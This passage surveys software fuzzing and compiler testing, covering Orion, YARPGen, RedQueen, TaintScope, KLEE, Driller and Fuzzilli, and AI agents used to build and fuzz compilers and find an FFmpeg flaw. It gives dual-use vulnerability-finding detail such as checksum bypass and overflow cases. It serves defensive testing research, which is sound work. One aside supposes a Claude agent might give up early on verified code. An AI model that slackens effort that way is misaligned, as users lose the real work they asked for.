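Programs that must behave the same only on chosen inputs, and may differ on others, are easy to produce. Orion, the tool that Le and colleagues built, runs a program on the chosen inputs, records which statements never ran, and deletes some of them at random. The deletions can't change the result on those inputs, so if the original and the variant give different results on them after compilation, the compiler has a bug.

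Deleting code that never runs can change what the compiler does, because the compiler has to produce code for all inputs. In one test from GCC's collection, a function checked ten values and aborted the program if any was wrong. None was, so Orion could delete some of the abort statements. The shorter function was small enough for Clang to inline. One optimisation then combined three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. This read went past the end of the data, so a later optimisation treated it as undefined behaviour and left out the instructions that should have set the values. Clang had compiled the original test correctly.

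In eleven months, Orion found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of them miscompilations. It found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found over several years, even though GCC's developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found. But Csmith generated nearly all of Orion's starting programs. UC Davis, where the work began, lists 1,602 reported bugs for the whole project, of which developers had fixed 1,007.

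*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that avoids undefined behaviour without adding Csmith's extra checks to the finished program. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable as it writes the program, and if an addition would overflow, it writes a subtraction instead. It found bugs in the Intel compiler, GCC and LLVM.

| Tool | Period of testing | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs | Other | Miscompilations |
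|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 3 years, to 2011 | 79 | 202 | At least 44 | 95 of the 281 in GCC and LLVM |
| Orion | 11 months, to 2014 | 79 | 68 | Not counted | 95 of 147 |
| YARPGen | 2 years, published 2020 | 83 | 62 | 76 (Intel) | 106 of 221 |

The totals show that new methods kept finding bugs in GCC and LLVM after years of random testing. They aren't a fair way to compare the tools, because each team tested different versions of the compilers and put in a different amount of effort.

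### Why a generator stops finding bugs

In July 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith programs through LLVM overnight without a crash or miscompilation. Even-Mendoza and colleagues call such a compiler "immune" to the fuzzer, meaning that the fuzzer either cannot trigger the remaining bugs or is extremely unlikely to.

A generator cannot reach some bugs because of how it writes programs. For example, many optimisations look for a particular pattern of arithmetic, which disappears when Csmith puts every operation inside a safety check. Even-Mendoza and colleagues modified Csmith to remove unnecessary checks and relax some of its other rules, and used separate tools to detect undefined behaviour. The modified version found seven new miscompilations in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that ordinary Csmith had missed despite intensive testing.

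Random programs can trigger other bugs, but only rarely. Livinskii and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which one bug affects 1% of random programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%. Finding the third takes a million programs on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it will not appear in the first million. In one experiment, they tried to trigger 22 LLVM crash bugs that YARPGen had found before. After 72 hours on a 32-thread machine, 13 had not appeared.

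YARPGen is designed to delay this by changing which code patterns it generates most often from one program to the next. It might use only bitwise operators in one part of a program, or reuse an earlier constant, because some optimisations apply only to such patterns. For the nine bugs that did reappear, Livinskii and colleagues repeated the test with this feature turned off. Four of the nine then disappeared, although two others became more common. The team designed the feature using their knowledge of how optimising compilers work, and they doubted that anyone could meaningfully automate this kind of insight.

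### Compiler fuzzing in 2026

Compilers that have had less random testing still fail quickly. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a team of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks. The compiler could compile Linux, but in early fuzzing it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen on the compiler repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. Most of the bugs were basic mistakes about the rules of C, such as whether a number was signed. After 11 fixes, he found no more bugs with about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith, but he expects that more remain in parts of the language that the two generators don't use. Regehr never tried to understand the compiler's code,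 and wrote that he didn't know whether the fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work.

In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), Justin Lebar describes having AI agents write a fuzzer for ptxas, Nvidia's low-level compiler for graphics processors. In three days the fuzzer found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and about 80 after another week, though some of them probably share a cause. After that, it found new bugs much more slowly.

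New generators also continue to find bugs in GCC and LLVM. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in 72 hours, but 79 of them were in the front ends, and only 48 came from programs that the compilers should have accepted. The bugs it describes are crashes and similar failures, which can be detected without comparing compilers. *GapForge* (2026) targets compiler code that earlier tests had not covered. It found 12 failures, four of them miscompilations.

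### Fuzzing a verified compression library

Lean is a programming language in which developers can also write proofs about their programs and have a computer check them. In 2026, ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of their main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

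That theorem would also be true of a library that left all data unchanged, so the project also needs its other proofs, which are about the compression format itself.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes gave a Claude agent the code, the fuzzer AFL++ and several sanitizers. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

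One was a heap overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime. The runtime is the C++ code that every Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, it reserved *n* + 24, but a 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file asked for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserved only 23:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

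It then read the file's contents into this tiny space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The developers fixed it in version 4.29.1, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. If an archive listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An attacker could use this denial-of-service vulnerability to shut down a service. The agents had not proved anything about this part of the code.

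As kirancodes observes, this is much like the CompCert result, since both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. But the clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it was for CompCert, because Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The fuzzers also didn't find a memory error in the archive reader's own code, which had no proofs.

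### What testing and proof add to each other

A proof covers even the very rare cases that a fuzzer may never generate. Developers must also write down exactly when each rewrite is valid in order to prove it correct. This is probably why CompCert lacked the faulty safety checks that were common in GCC and LLVM. For most compilers, nobody had written these conditions down precisely, so Yang and colleagues argue that automated verification tools had nothing to check the code against.

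Proof can also improve the tests. Livinskii and colleagues used a theorem prover to confirm that some of YARPGen's replacements avoid undefined behaviour. When Le and colleagues shortened failing programs for bug reports, they used CompCert where possible to reject versions that were no longer valid C.

Testing runs the whole system, including the parts that a proof assumes are correct. In CompCert, these parts included the unverified front end and the description of the PowerPC processor, and in lean-zip they included Lean's runtime. Leroy also used Csmith to check CompCert's formal definition of C, on which the proof depends.

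Tools that check proofs are programs too, and can have bugs. Alive2 tries to prove whether an LLVM optimisation is correct. To test it, Regehr and Livinskii (2024), in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, changed YARPGen to produce pairs of slightly different functions, and kept only the pairs that gave different results when run. Alive2 should reject all of these pairs, so any it accepts reveals a bug. They found very few such bugs, though they suspected that more remained in features their tests didn't exercise. Lean's developers also use differential testing to find bugs in proof checkers. Several teams have independently written their own checkers for Lean proofs, and according to Lean's June 2026 presentation, disagreements between them can expose bugs that no single checker would catch.

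## Magic values, checksums and deep program states

Files often begin with a magic value, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies their format, and a fuzzer can't find the bugs behind a check for this value until one of its inputs passes. If a program tests four of these bytes in a single 32-bit comparison instead of nested one-byte comparisons, the fuzzer gets no feedback for matching only some of them. A uniformly random guess at all four passes with probability 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

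Longer values are much harder to guess. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the eight-byte value `MAGICHDR`. At a thousand runs a second, random guessing would take about 585 million years on average to find it.

A tester can often get past a magic value by starting from a valid file, since most mutations leave the first few bytes alone. This doesn't work for a checksum, which is a number that the file's creator calculates from the contents and stores in the file. The program repeats the calculation and rejects the file if the two numbers differ. Almost any mutation of the contents changes the correct checksum, so the program rejects the new file unless the mutation also happens to write the new checksum in the right place. For a 32-bit checksum, the chance of this is again about 1 in 2³² for each new input.

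Aschermann's team measured the effects of magic values and checksums separately on lodepng, a small library that reads PNG images. A PNG file consists of chunks, each with a four-byte magic value and a checksum, and the compressed pixel data have a second checksum. The team ran kAFL, a fuzzer modelled on AFL, 15 times for an hour in each configuration. A dictionary of PNG's magic values greatly increased coverage when the checksum tests were disabled. When they were enabled, kAFL reached very little of the code, with or without the dictionary.

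### Splitting comparisons

A compiler can provide the missing feedback by turning one long comparison into several short ones. The AFL extension laf-intel does this when it compiles the program under test. Finding `MAGICHDR` then takes as few as 2,048 tries on average.

The laf-intel extension needs the source code and splits only the kinds of comparison its designers included. For example, the archive utility ar checks the start of a file with `strncmp`, which compares two strings up to a given length. The version of laf-intel that Aschermann and colleagues tested handled two similar functions but not `strncmp`, and they say this is why it covered less of ar than their own fuzzer did. Another tool can split comparisons in compiled programs, but its developers reported that laf-intel ran more than seven times as many inputs per second.

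Splitting comparisons into single-byte checks doesn't help much with checksums. A fuzzer could find the right checksum for one file byte by byte, but the next change to the contents would make it wrong again. The edges for a partly correct checksum would no longer be new, so the fuzzer would get no feedback while searching for the new checksum.

### Copying the compared values

At the moment of a comparison, the program usually has the right answer in memory. RedQueen, the fuzzer that Aschermann's team built on kAFL, reads it from there:

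1. Run the program once on a stored input, such as `TestSeedInput`, and record the two values in each comparison. Here the program compares `TestSeed` with `MAGICHDR`.
2. Look for the first value in the input.
3. Replace it with the second value, which gives `MAGICHDRInput`.
4. Run the program on the new input and keep it if it reaches new code.

RedQueen cannot distinguish equality tests from "less than" tests, so it also tries values one higher and one lower. It also handles common encodings of a number, such as reversed byte order or decimal digits.

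Sometimes the first value occurs in thousands of places. The smallest valid Linux ext4 disk image, for instance, is 64 kilobytes and consists mostly of zeros. RedQueen therefore makes a copy of the input and fills it with as many random bytes as it can without changing the program's path. The compared value usually occurs only once in this copy, which identifies where to make the replacement.

Recording the comparisons often slows the program by a factor of 50 or more, but RedQueen records them only once for each stored input. In five ten-hour runs on each of eight programs from GNU binutils, it covered more code than the other tools, although in two of the comparisons its lead could easily have been due to chance. It also found 65 new bugs in widely used software. AFL++'s CmpLog option uses comparison values in a similar way.

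One of the 65 bugs was in mruby, a version of the Ruby language for small devices. When mruby enlarged a string, it rounded the new size up to a power of two, which could overflow and give a negative number. The programmers had included a check for negative sizes, but signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the compiler assumed that a power of two is always positive and deleted the check. Someone reading the source code would have seen a working safeguard that was missing from the program RedQueen tested.

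Copying values works only if the compared value appears in the input in a recognisable form. Aschermann and colleagues list three cases where it doesn't: the program decompresses the data first, looks up a string in a table and uses only the number stored there, or decodes the data from base64, which represents binary data as text. They could have handled base64 by adding a decoder, but they expected the other two cases to be hard for symbolic execution as well.

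### Removing the check

A tester can also change the program so that the check always passes. *TaintScope* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) describes an automatic way to do this for compiled programs, without the source code. The tool first looks for branches that depend on many bytes of the input. It then runs the program on valid and damaged files and looks for a branch that always goes one way for the valid files and the other way for the damaged ones. In Adobe Acrobat, the first step left 5,805 candidates and the second left only the PNG checksum test.

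TaintScope forces that branch to go the "valid" way and fuzzes the altered program. If an input causes a crash, the tool must then repair the checksum so that the input also crashes the original program. It keeps the contents fixed, lets the program calculate the correct checksum, and writes that number into the file. This avoids having to find contents that match a given checksum, which can be very hard. The repairs that Wang and colleagues timed took between about five and ten minutes each.

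The tool found 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 12 of them by bypassing a checksum. One was in wxWidgets, a library for building user interfaces. If a PNG file specified an extremely large width, the library could run out of memory while loading it and then free the same blocks of memory twice. The width is inside a chunk that has a checksum, so a fuzzer that changed the width at random would almost never have produced a file that passed the checksum test.

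TaintScope can bypass a digital signature in the altered program, but it can't produce a valid signature for the original program, because that requires a secret key. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers turn off such defences during testing.

*T-Fuzz*, by Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, goes further and removes any check that the fuzzer cannot get past. This lets the fuzzer reach more code but creates false alarms. Removing a test for a magic value is harmless because the test only filters out unsuitable files, but a test of a packet's length may prevent a memory error, and removing it makes the program crash in ways the original never would. T-Fuzz uses symbolic execution to separate the real bugs from the false ones, but wrongly discards between 6% and 30% of the real ones. When a checksum is too complicated for this step, a person has to examine the crash.

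### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution treats a check as an equation. Consider a program that reads two 32-bit numbers, *x* and *y*:

```
if x > 100:
    if y == 3 * x + 7:
        if x % 10 == 4:
            crash
```

The last condition means that *x* leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. A random pair passes all three tests about once in 43 billion tries. A symbolic tool can start from any input, such as two zeros, and record the conditions that held as the program ran, which are called the path condition. The tool then negates the last condition and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, to find an input that meets the new list.

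| Run | Input | Path condition | Next problem for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 0, *y* = 0 | *x* ≤ 100 | *x* > 100 |
| 2 | *x* = 101, *y* = 0 | *x* > 100, *y* ≠ 3*x* + 7 | *x* > 100, *y* = 3*x* + 7 |
| 3 | *x* = 101, *y* = 310 | *x* > 100, *y* = 3*x* + 7, remainder ≠ 4 | *x* > 100, *y* = 3*x* + 7, remainder = 4 |
| 4 | *x* = 104, *y* = 319 | All three tests passed | None: the program crashes |

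RedQueen could pass the second test by copying 310 into *y*, but it would probably have trouble with the third, because the remainder doesn't appear in the input and any change to *x* makes *y* wrong. The solver handles both conditions at once.

KLEE, a tool from Stanford, doesn't need a starting input. It treats the whole input as unknown and, whenever both sides of a branch are possible, copies the program state and follows both. It also adds branches before dangerous operations. At each division, for example, it uses the solver to check whether any input on the current path could make the divisor zero.

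Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) ran their tool KLEE for about an hour on each of 89 GNU core utilities, basic UNIX commands such as `ls` and `sort`. Its tests covered 84.5% of the utilities' own lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the test suite the developers had built up over 15 years. Random tests on 15 of the utilities covered less than the developers' tests on average, and running 44% more random tests increased coverage by only about 1%. But the developers' tests also check that output is correct, whereas KLEE on its own detects only crashes and similar failures.

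KLEE found ten bugs in the core utilities, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. Across all 452 programs in the study it found 56 serious bugs. One of the old bugs was in pr, which lays out text for printing. When pr converts a tab to spaces, it subtracts the remainder of the current position from the tab width. With tabs eight characters wide, this gives at most 8 spaces, as long as the position isn't negative. Seven backspaces at the start of a line make the position −7, and in C the remainder of −7 divided by 8 is −7:

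8 − (−7) = 15

The program then writes 15 spaces where there is room for only 8. Cadar and his co-authors give this as an example of code that is hard to reason about by hand.

They also used KLEE for differential testing, by giving the same unknown input to the core utilities and to their equivalents in BusyBox, a collection for small devices. If the solver finds no input on a path that makes the two outputs differ, this proves that the programs agree for every input that follows that path, but not for inputs that follow other paths. Some of the differences they found were bugs. For instance, BusyBox's version of comm treated two different files as identical.

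Microsoft's SAGE also uses symbolic execution. According to Wang and colleagues, it found serious bugs in large Windows applications that were already on sale.

### Where symbolic execution gets stuck

A program with *n* independent branches has up to 2*ⁿ* paths, and a loop can add another branch on every pass. With a one-gigabyte memory limit, the peak number of states KLEE tracked at once averaged 51,385 across the core utilities. The highest peak was 95,982, for hostid, a command that only prints a number identifying the computer.

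These were small programs, most with fewer than 4,000 executable lines including library code. Aschermann and colleagues later gave KLEE ten hours on each of the eight binutils programs, and it covered less code than RedQueen on every one.

The solver also has limits. KLEE spent 92% of its time waiting for the solver when its optimisations for simplifying and reusing queries were turned off. Peng and colleagues say that even an ordinary checksum leads to formulas too complicated for modern solvers if the contents are unknown. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can work out the contents from the result. If a file contains its own hash, a tool can settle the contents first and then calculate the hash from them, as TaintScope does. But if a program hashes a password and compares the result with a built-in number, the solver has to find a password that produces that number,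 which amounts to breaking the hash.

Hybrid fuzzers use symbolic execution only where fuzzing has stopped making progress. Driller runs AFL until it stops reaching new code, solves for an input that gets past the check that blocked it, and passes that input to AFL. QSYM, a later hybrid, speeds up the symbolic step by applying it only to the instructions that process the input.

In Driller's own evaluation, AFL alone crashed 68 of the programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems, and Driller crashed 77. When Peng and colleagues tested 296 of the contest's programs, AFL found bugs in 105, Driller in 121 and T-Fuzz in 166. Driller succeeded on only about 15% more programs than AFL, or fewer, in both tests, so most of the programs it crashed could be crashed without a solver. T-Fuzz's larger gain suggests that checks were still hiding bugs in many of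 the programs where Driller found none, although T-Fuzz's developers ran that comparison.

### Bugs in code that has already run

All these methods try to reach new code. Reaching new code doesn't help when a fuzzer has already run the faulty line but with harmless values, as in GitHub's example of the web server that divides by zero only when the padding is 4,312. CmpLog wouldn't help either, because it records the values in comparisons and this line has no comparison. KLEE's automatic check before each division should find the bug if KLEE reaches the line.

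GitHub's remedy, called value coverage, rewards inputs that put a variable in a new range. Options in the Clang compiler and the fuzzer libFuzzer together do this for the numbers in divisions, but a tester can apply them only to whole files or functions. GitHub's version works on single variables, and the ranges can have different sizes. If one range runs from 4,096 to 8,191, the fuzzer keeps the first input whose padding falls inside it. A random guess within that range then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being exactly right.

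Other bugs need more data or time than a fuzzer normally allows. An integer overflow in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, requires an input of more than two gigabytes. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte by default, because larger ones take longer to run and give the fuzzer many more bytes it could change.

Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, had a bug that took 12 hours to trigger in GitHub's demonstration. The library counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count falls to zero. The count was a 32-bit number, so adding one to it 2³² times (about 4.3 billion) brought it back to zero while the object was still in use. A fuzzer typically allows 1 to 10 milliseconds for each input. At the demonstration's speed, the count would reach only about 1,000 in 10 milliseconds.

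GitHub says that mainstream fuzzers currently cannot effectively find bugs like these two, and recommends static analysis, symbolic methods or reading the code. Someone reading the code can see that a counter is 32 bits wide and ask what happens when it overflows, without waiting 12 hours. But the slowness made Poppler's bug unrealistic to exploit, so missing a bug of this kind may not matter much in practice.

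### A video frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read and write video, contained a flaw in its decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. No fuzzer had reported the flaw in 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's language model found it.

H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups these into slices. After decoding a macroblock, FFmpeg smooths its edges, which sometimes requires pixels from a neighbouring macroblock in the same slice. To check whether two macroblocks are in the same slice, FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock position. The table also has padding entries for positions just outside the frame.

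Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits, and nothing in the code limited how high it could go. Before decoding, FFmpeg sets every bit in the table to 1, so each entry holds 65,535. This value is a sentinel, a special value that here means "no slice owns this position".

An ordinary frame has only a few slices, so none of them is numbered 65,535. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535. The table below shows what happens when the decoder checks the macroblock to the left.

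| Slice being decoded | Left neighbour | Entry for the neighbour | Decoder's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A macroblock in slice 7 | 7 | Same slice (correct) |
| 7 | None, at the frame's edge | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
| 65,535 | None, at the frame's edge | 65,535 | Same slice (wrong) |

In the third case, the decoder treats a nonexistent macroblock as real and writes outside its allotted memory, which crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because the write covers only a few bytes and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

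The sentinel dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 decoder. It was a bug from then on, but became a vulnerability only when they reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer has missed the weakness since then. Nobody can be certain of this, because someone could have found it and kept it secret.

News reports often say that automated tools had tested the faulty line five million times. PiunikaWeb (2026) attributes the number to Anthropic. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement accompanying the technical post, says that testing tools had "hit" the line that many times. This is a count of how often the line ran, which can be far higher than the number of tests because one test can run a line thousands of times.

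Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at five million, but that may not be many executions for a line in a video decoder. A high-definition frame has about 8,160 macroblocks. If the line runs once for each, five million executions correspond to about 613 frames, or 25 seconds of video. No execution could have triggered the bug unless the slice counter had reached 65,535.

Coverage feedback would hardly have helped a fuzzer raise the counter to 65,535. AFL puts every count of 128 or more in the same bucket, so after saving an input with 128 slices, it would not save one with 10,000 just for having more. Symbolic execution would have to follow a path that runs the slice-reading code 65,536 times, with new branches on each pass. Someone reading the code only needs to compare the size of the counter with the size of the table's entries and notice that 65,535 already has another meaning. But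 each fact is easy to overlook, and FFmpeg's own developers had worked on this code for years.

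## The human knowledge that automated testing depends on

A software library runs only when another program calls it, so someone has to write that program, called a harness, before a fuzzer can test a library like FFmpeg's. They may also give the fuzzer a grammar, a set of example files or a rule that the output should obey. This work takes some understanding, though less than predicting a flaw does, and a person can do it well without suspecting where the bugs are. But a fuzzer tends to miss bugs that lie outside what its users thought to include.

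### Harnesses

Whoever writes a harness has to know which arguments each function needs, how to fill in the data structures it expects, and which other functions must run first. According to CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), a generic harness without this information often fails at the first check for a properly prepared state or produces false alarms.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) has an example of each problem. In the database SQLite, the function `sqlite3_blob_open` opens a value stored in a table, so the table has to exist already. One harness called the function without creating a table and ran into a null pointer. Another harness, for the compression library Snappy, freed some memory and then passed Snappy a pointer to it. AddressSanitizer reported a use-after-free inside Snappy, although the mistake was in the harness. A sanitizer's report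 therefore shows that a memory error occurred, but someone still has to work out whether the harness or the library caused it.

A missing harness is harder to notice than a faulty one because it produces no report. The GNOME desktop uses the GStreamer library to play media files and, on Ubuntu, to make thumbnails whenever someone opens a folder of them. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub, GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and those for the compression library bzip2 covered 93% of its code. A fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never runs, though GitHub doesn't say how many of the 29 were in the 81% of GStreamer that the harnesses didn't cover.

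Poppler, the PDF library, looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the libraries it relies on for fonts and images had low coverage, which suggests that nobody had compiled them with the instructions that record edges, so the fuzzer got no feedback from them. Evince, a document viewer, uses Poppler for PDF files and another library, DjVuLibre, for an older format called DjVu. The OSS-Fuzz build didn't include DjVuLibre, even though Evince installs it by default. GitHub's researchers found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre and showed that an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened one malicious file.

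Exiv2 reads and writes the information stored with photographs, such as the camera model. It had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years, and fuzzing had found several vulnerabilities, yet researchers kept reporting new ones. According to GitHub, this happened because people who fuzz media software concentrate on decoders, which read files from strangers, and neglect the encoders that write files. Decoders are a reasonable guess about where attackers will strike, but services that convert files or make thumbnails also run encoders on strangers' data.

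In all three projects, a person had decided what to test, and the fuzzer could not check whether that decision was right. GitHub adds that some developers treat enrolment in OSS-Fuzz as a formality, and that a few enrolled projects don't compile there, so the service isn't testing them.

### Fuzzilli and its intermediate language

Some programs need more help than a harness can give. A JavaScript engine takes whole programs as input, and as Salls, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Level Fuzzing*, note, ordinary mutations rarely produce the highly structured input that an interpreter expects. Take this line:

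```
Math.sin(13.37)
```

Flipping the last bit of the opening parenthesis turns it into a closing one, and the engine's parser rejects the program. Flipping the last bit of the `i` gives `Math.shn(13.37)`. The parser accepts this, but it fails when it runs because there is no such function.

A grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text, prevents the first kind of failure. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, prevents it in another way. It keeps every program in an intermediate language called FuzzIL and translates it into JavaScript only to run it. In FuzzIL the line above becomes four instructions:

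```
v0 <- LoadFloat '13.37'
v1 <- LoadInt '42'
v2 <- LoadBuiltin 'Math'
v3 <- CallMethod v2, 'sin', [v0]
```

The second instruction gives the fuzzer another value to use in mutations. Every input to an instruction is a variable, and the program must define each variable before using it. Fuzzilli can therefore replace `v0` in the last line with `v1` and get `Math.sin(42)`, or replace `sin` with the name of another method. It can also copy the last instruction into a different program, along with the instructions that produce its inputs. No mutation can unbalance parentheses because FuzzIL has none. According to Fuzzilli's documentation, the language can express only programs with valid JavaScript syntax.

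A program with valid syntax can still fail. If Fuzzilli replaces `v2` with `v1`, the program calls `sin` on the number 42, and the engine raises an exception. Fuzzilli's designers wanted to test the engine's just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces fast machine code for a function only after the function has run many times, based on the types of value it usually receives. An early exception ends the program long before the JIT compiler runs.

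Older JavaScript fuzzers wrapped each statement in a `try-catch` block so that the program could continue after an exception. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) explain in *FUZZILLI* that this works badly for testing JIT compilers, because the blocks break up the program's flow and prevent the compiler from performing many of its optimisations. When they added such blocks to programs that had triggered bugs, most of the programs stopped triggering them.

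Fuzzilli makes exceptions less common in the programs it generates. It stores only programs that finished without one, makes small changes to them, and undoes any change that causes an exception. It also estimates each variable's type, so that when it generates a function call it can pick a variable that is probably a function. Between 50% and 75% of its programs then run without an exception. The designers didn't try for 100%, and according to the documentation, relying too much on type information would make the programs less varied. When Fuzzilli swaps one variable for another, it ignores types twice as often as it uses them.

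Groß and colleagues ran Fuzzilli on about 500 processor cores, in week-long sessions over six months, and found 17 vulnerabilities in the engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. The browser makers had been fuzzing these engines for years. All 17 were related to JIT compilation, and several were more than three years old.

Fuzzilli's designers knew a lot about how such compilers fail. In one early find, Safari's compiler had removed a type check because it assumed that creating an object could not run any other code. But a JavaScript program can run its own code at that moment and change the type of an array. The compiled function then treated a number as a memory address. Fuzzilli includes generators for patterns like this that have often caused bugs, and people set by hand how often it uses each one. Still, the generators aimed specifically at the JIT compiler contributed the least new coverage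 of any kind of mutation, which suggests that FuzzIL's general design mattered more. Coverage doesn't measure the number of bugs found, though, so the specialised generators may matter more than this implies.

Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, describes an old bug in Safari's engine that needed three things together: an array, a call that copies part of it, and an object that shrinks the array when the engine converts that object to a number. Coverage feedback rewards a fuzzer for finding each feature but not for combining them. Smith's team at Google gave its fuzzer, Fuzzilli, a mutation that records which properties the engine looks up on an object and then defines one of them as a function. The team also let researchers who suspect a particular part of the engine write a template, a program with gaps for Fuzzilli to fill.

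### Seed corpora

Example files contain knowledge too, even if whoever collected them never thought about it. A real photograph already includes the magic values, tables and markers that AFL needed six hours to assemble when starting from the word "hello".

Groß and colleagues measured how much a corpus contributes while comparing Fuzzilli with Superion, another JavaScript fuzzer. They gave Superion a public collection of JavaScript programs, mostly test cases from browser makers, and ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on 100 cores. These are the results for Safari's engine:

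| Fuzzer and starting point | Branch coverage before fuzzing | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Superion, full collection | 44.56% | 46.71% |
| Superion, random part of the collection | 17% | 28.14% |
| Fuzzilli, a one-line program | Not reported | 43.72% |

Superion finished first, but the files it started from already provided about 95% of its final coverage. With the smaller corpus it gained 11 percentage points, but the full corpus would have covered most or all of that without any fuzzing. A comparison of fuzzers that doesn't publish the seeds is therefore hard to interpret. Superion's developers had reported raising line coverage of the same engine from 52% to 78%, but Groß and colleagues, who started from nearly the same level with a different corpus, reached only 53%.

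A corpus also restricts the search. Groß and colleagues argue that fuzzers relying on existing programs have trouble finding vulnerabilities unlike those that similar programs would trigger, which is one reason they designed Fuzzilli to work without a corpus.

### Stated properties

To find a bug that doesn't crash the program, someone has to state a property, a rule that should hold for every input. Developers often write such rules into their code as assertions, which stop the program if a rule is broken.

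Groß and colleagues switched these assertions on, and many of their vulnerabilities first appeared as failed assertions or null-pointer errors. In one case, Safari's compiler assumed that a certain operation could never start garbage collection, the process that frees unused memory. An assertion failed when the operation did start it. To cause an actual memory error, the test program would also have had to trigger the collection at a particular moment and then use the freed object, which the team thought a fuzzer was unlikely to do by chance. The assertion, written by the engine's developers, let the fuzzer detect the flaw without causing a memory error.

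Another property is that a JIT compiler should make a program faster without changing its result. *FuzzJIT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added an oracle for JIT errors to a JavaScript fuzzer and found 33 new bugs in four engines in one month.

In property-based testing, the tester writes a property and describes the permitted inputs, and a tool generates inputs to search for a counterexample. A common property is that decoding an encoded value gives back the original, as in lean-zip's round-trip theorem.

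### Helping a fuzzer that is stuck

People can also supply knowledge while a campaign is running. Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Rise of the HaCRS* with Mechanical Phish, a system from the Cyber Grand Challenge that combines AFL with Driller. According to the preprint, Mechanical Phish starts from the word "fuzz" if nobody provides a seed.

The researchers hired 183 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, without requiring any knowledge of computer science. Each worker saw a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions and a terminal, and had to make the program do something new. The system then mutated what they had typed. The experiments used 85 contest programs and ran for eight hours in each configuration. The researchers paid the workers about $1,100 in total.

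| Source of inputs | Programs crashed | Median code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 0 | 47.19% |
| Non-experts and five computing professionals | 1 | 47.19% |
| AFL | 28 | 42.87% |
| AFL and Driller | 36 | 44.91% |
| AFL and people | 48 | 52.38% |
| AFL, Driller and people | 56 | 53.45% |

The non-experts covered more code than AFL did but did not crash any programs. One program played noughts and crosses, and crashed if someone finished a round and then typed `START OVER`. Neither AFL nor Driller could win a round. The non-experts won easily but typed `PLAY AGAIN`, which was harmless. The system took a winning session, changed those words to `START OVER` and crashed the program. In a pizza-ordering program, the non-experts reached 52% of the code and the automated tools reached 19%, because the menu required a crust, then cheese, then toppings.

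These workers had not read any code, but they understood games and pizza, and the programs were written for people who did. The team had selected programs with readable text, which favours human helpers. In programs that required technical knowledge and offered little to reason about, adding people to AFL left median coverage at 17.46%, while adding Driller raised it to 41.88%. Adding both raised it to 48.52%, so the workers helped once Driller had got AFL further into the programs.

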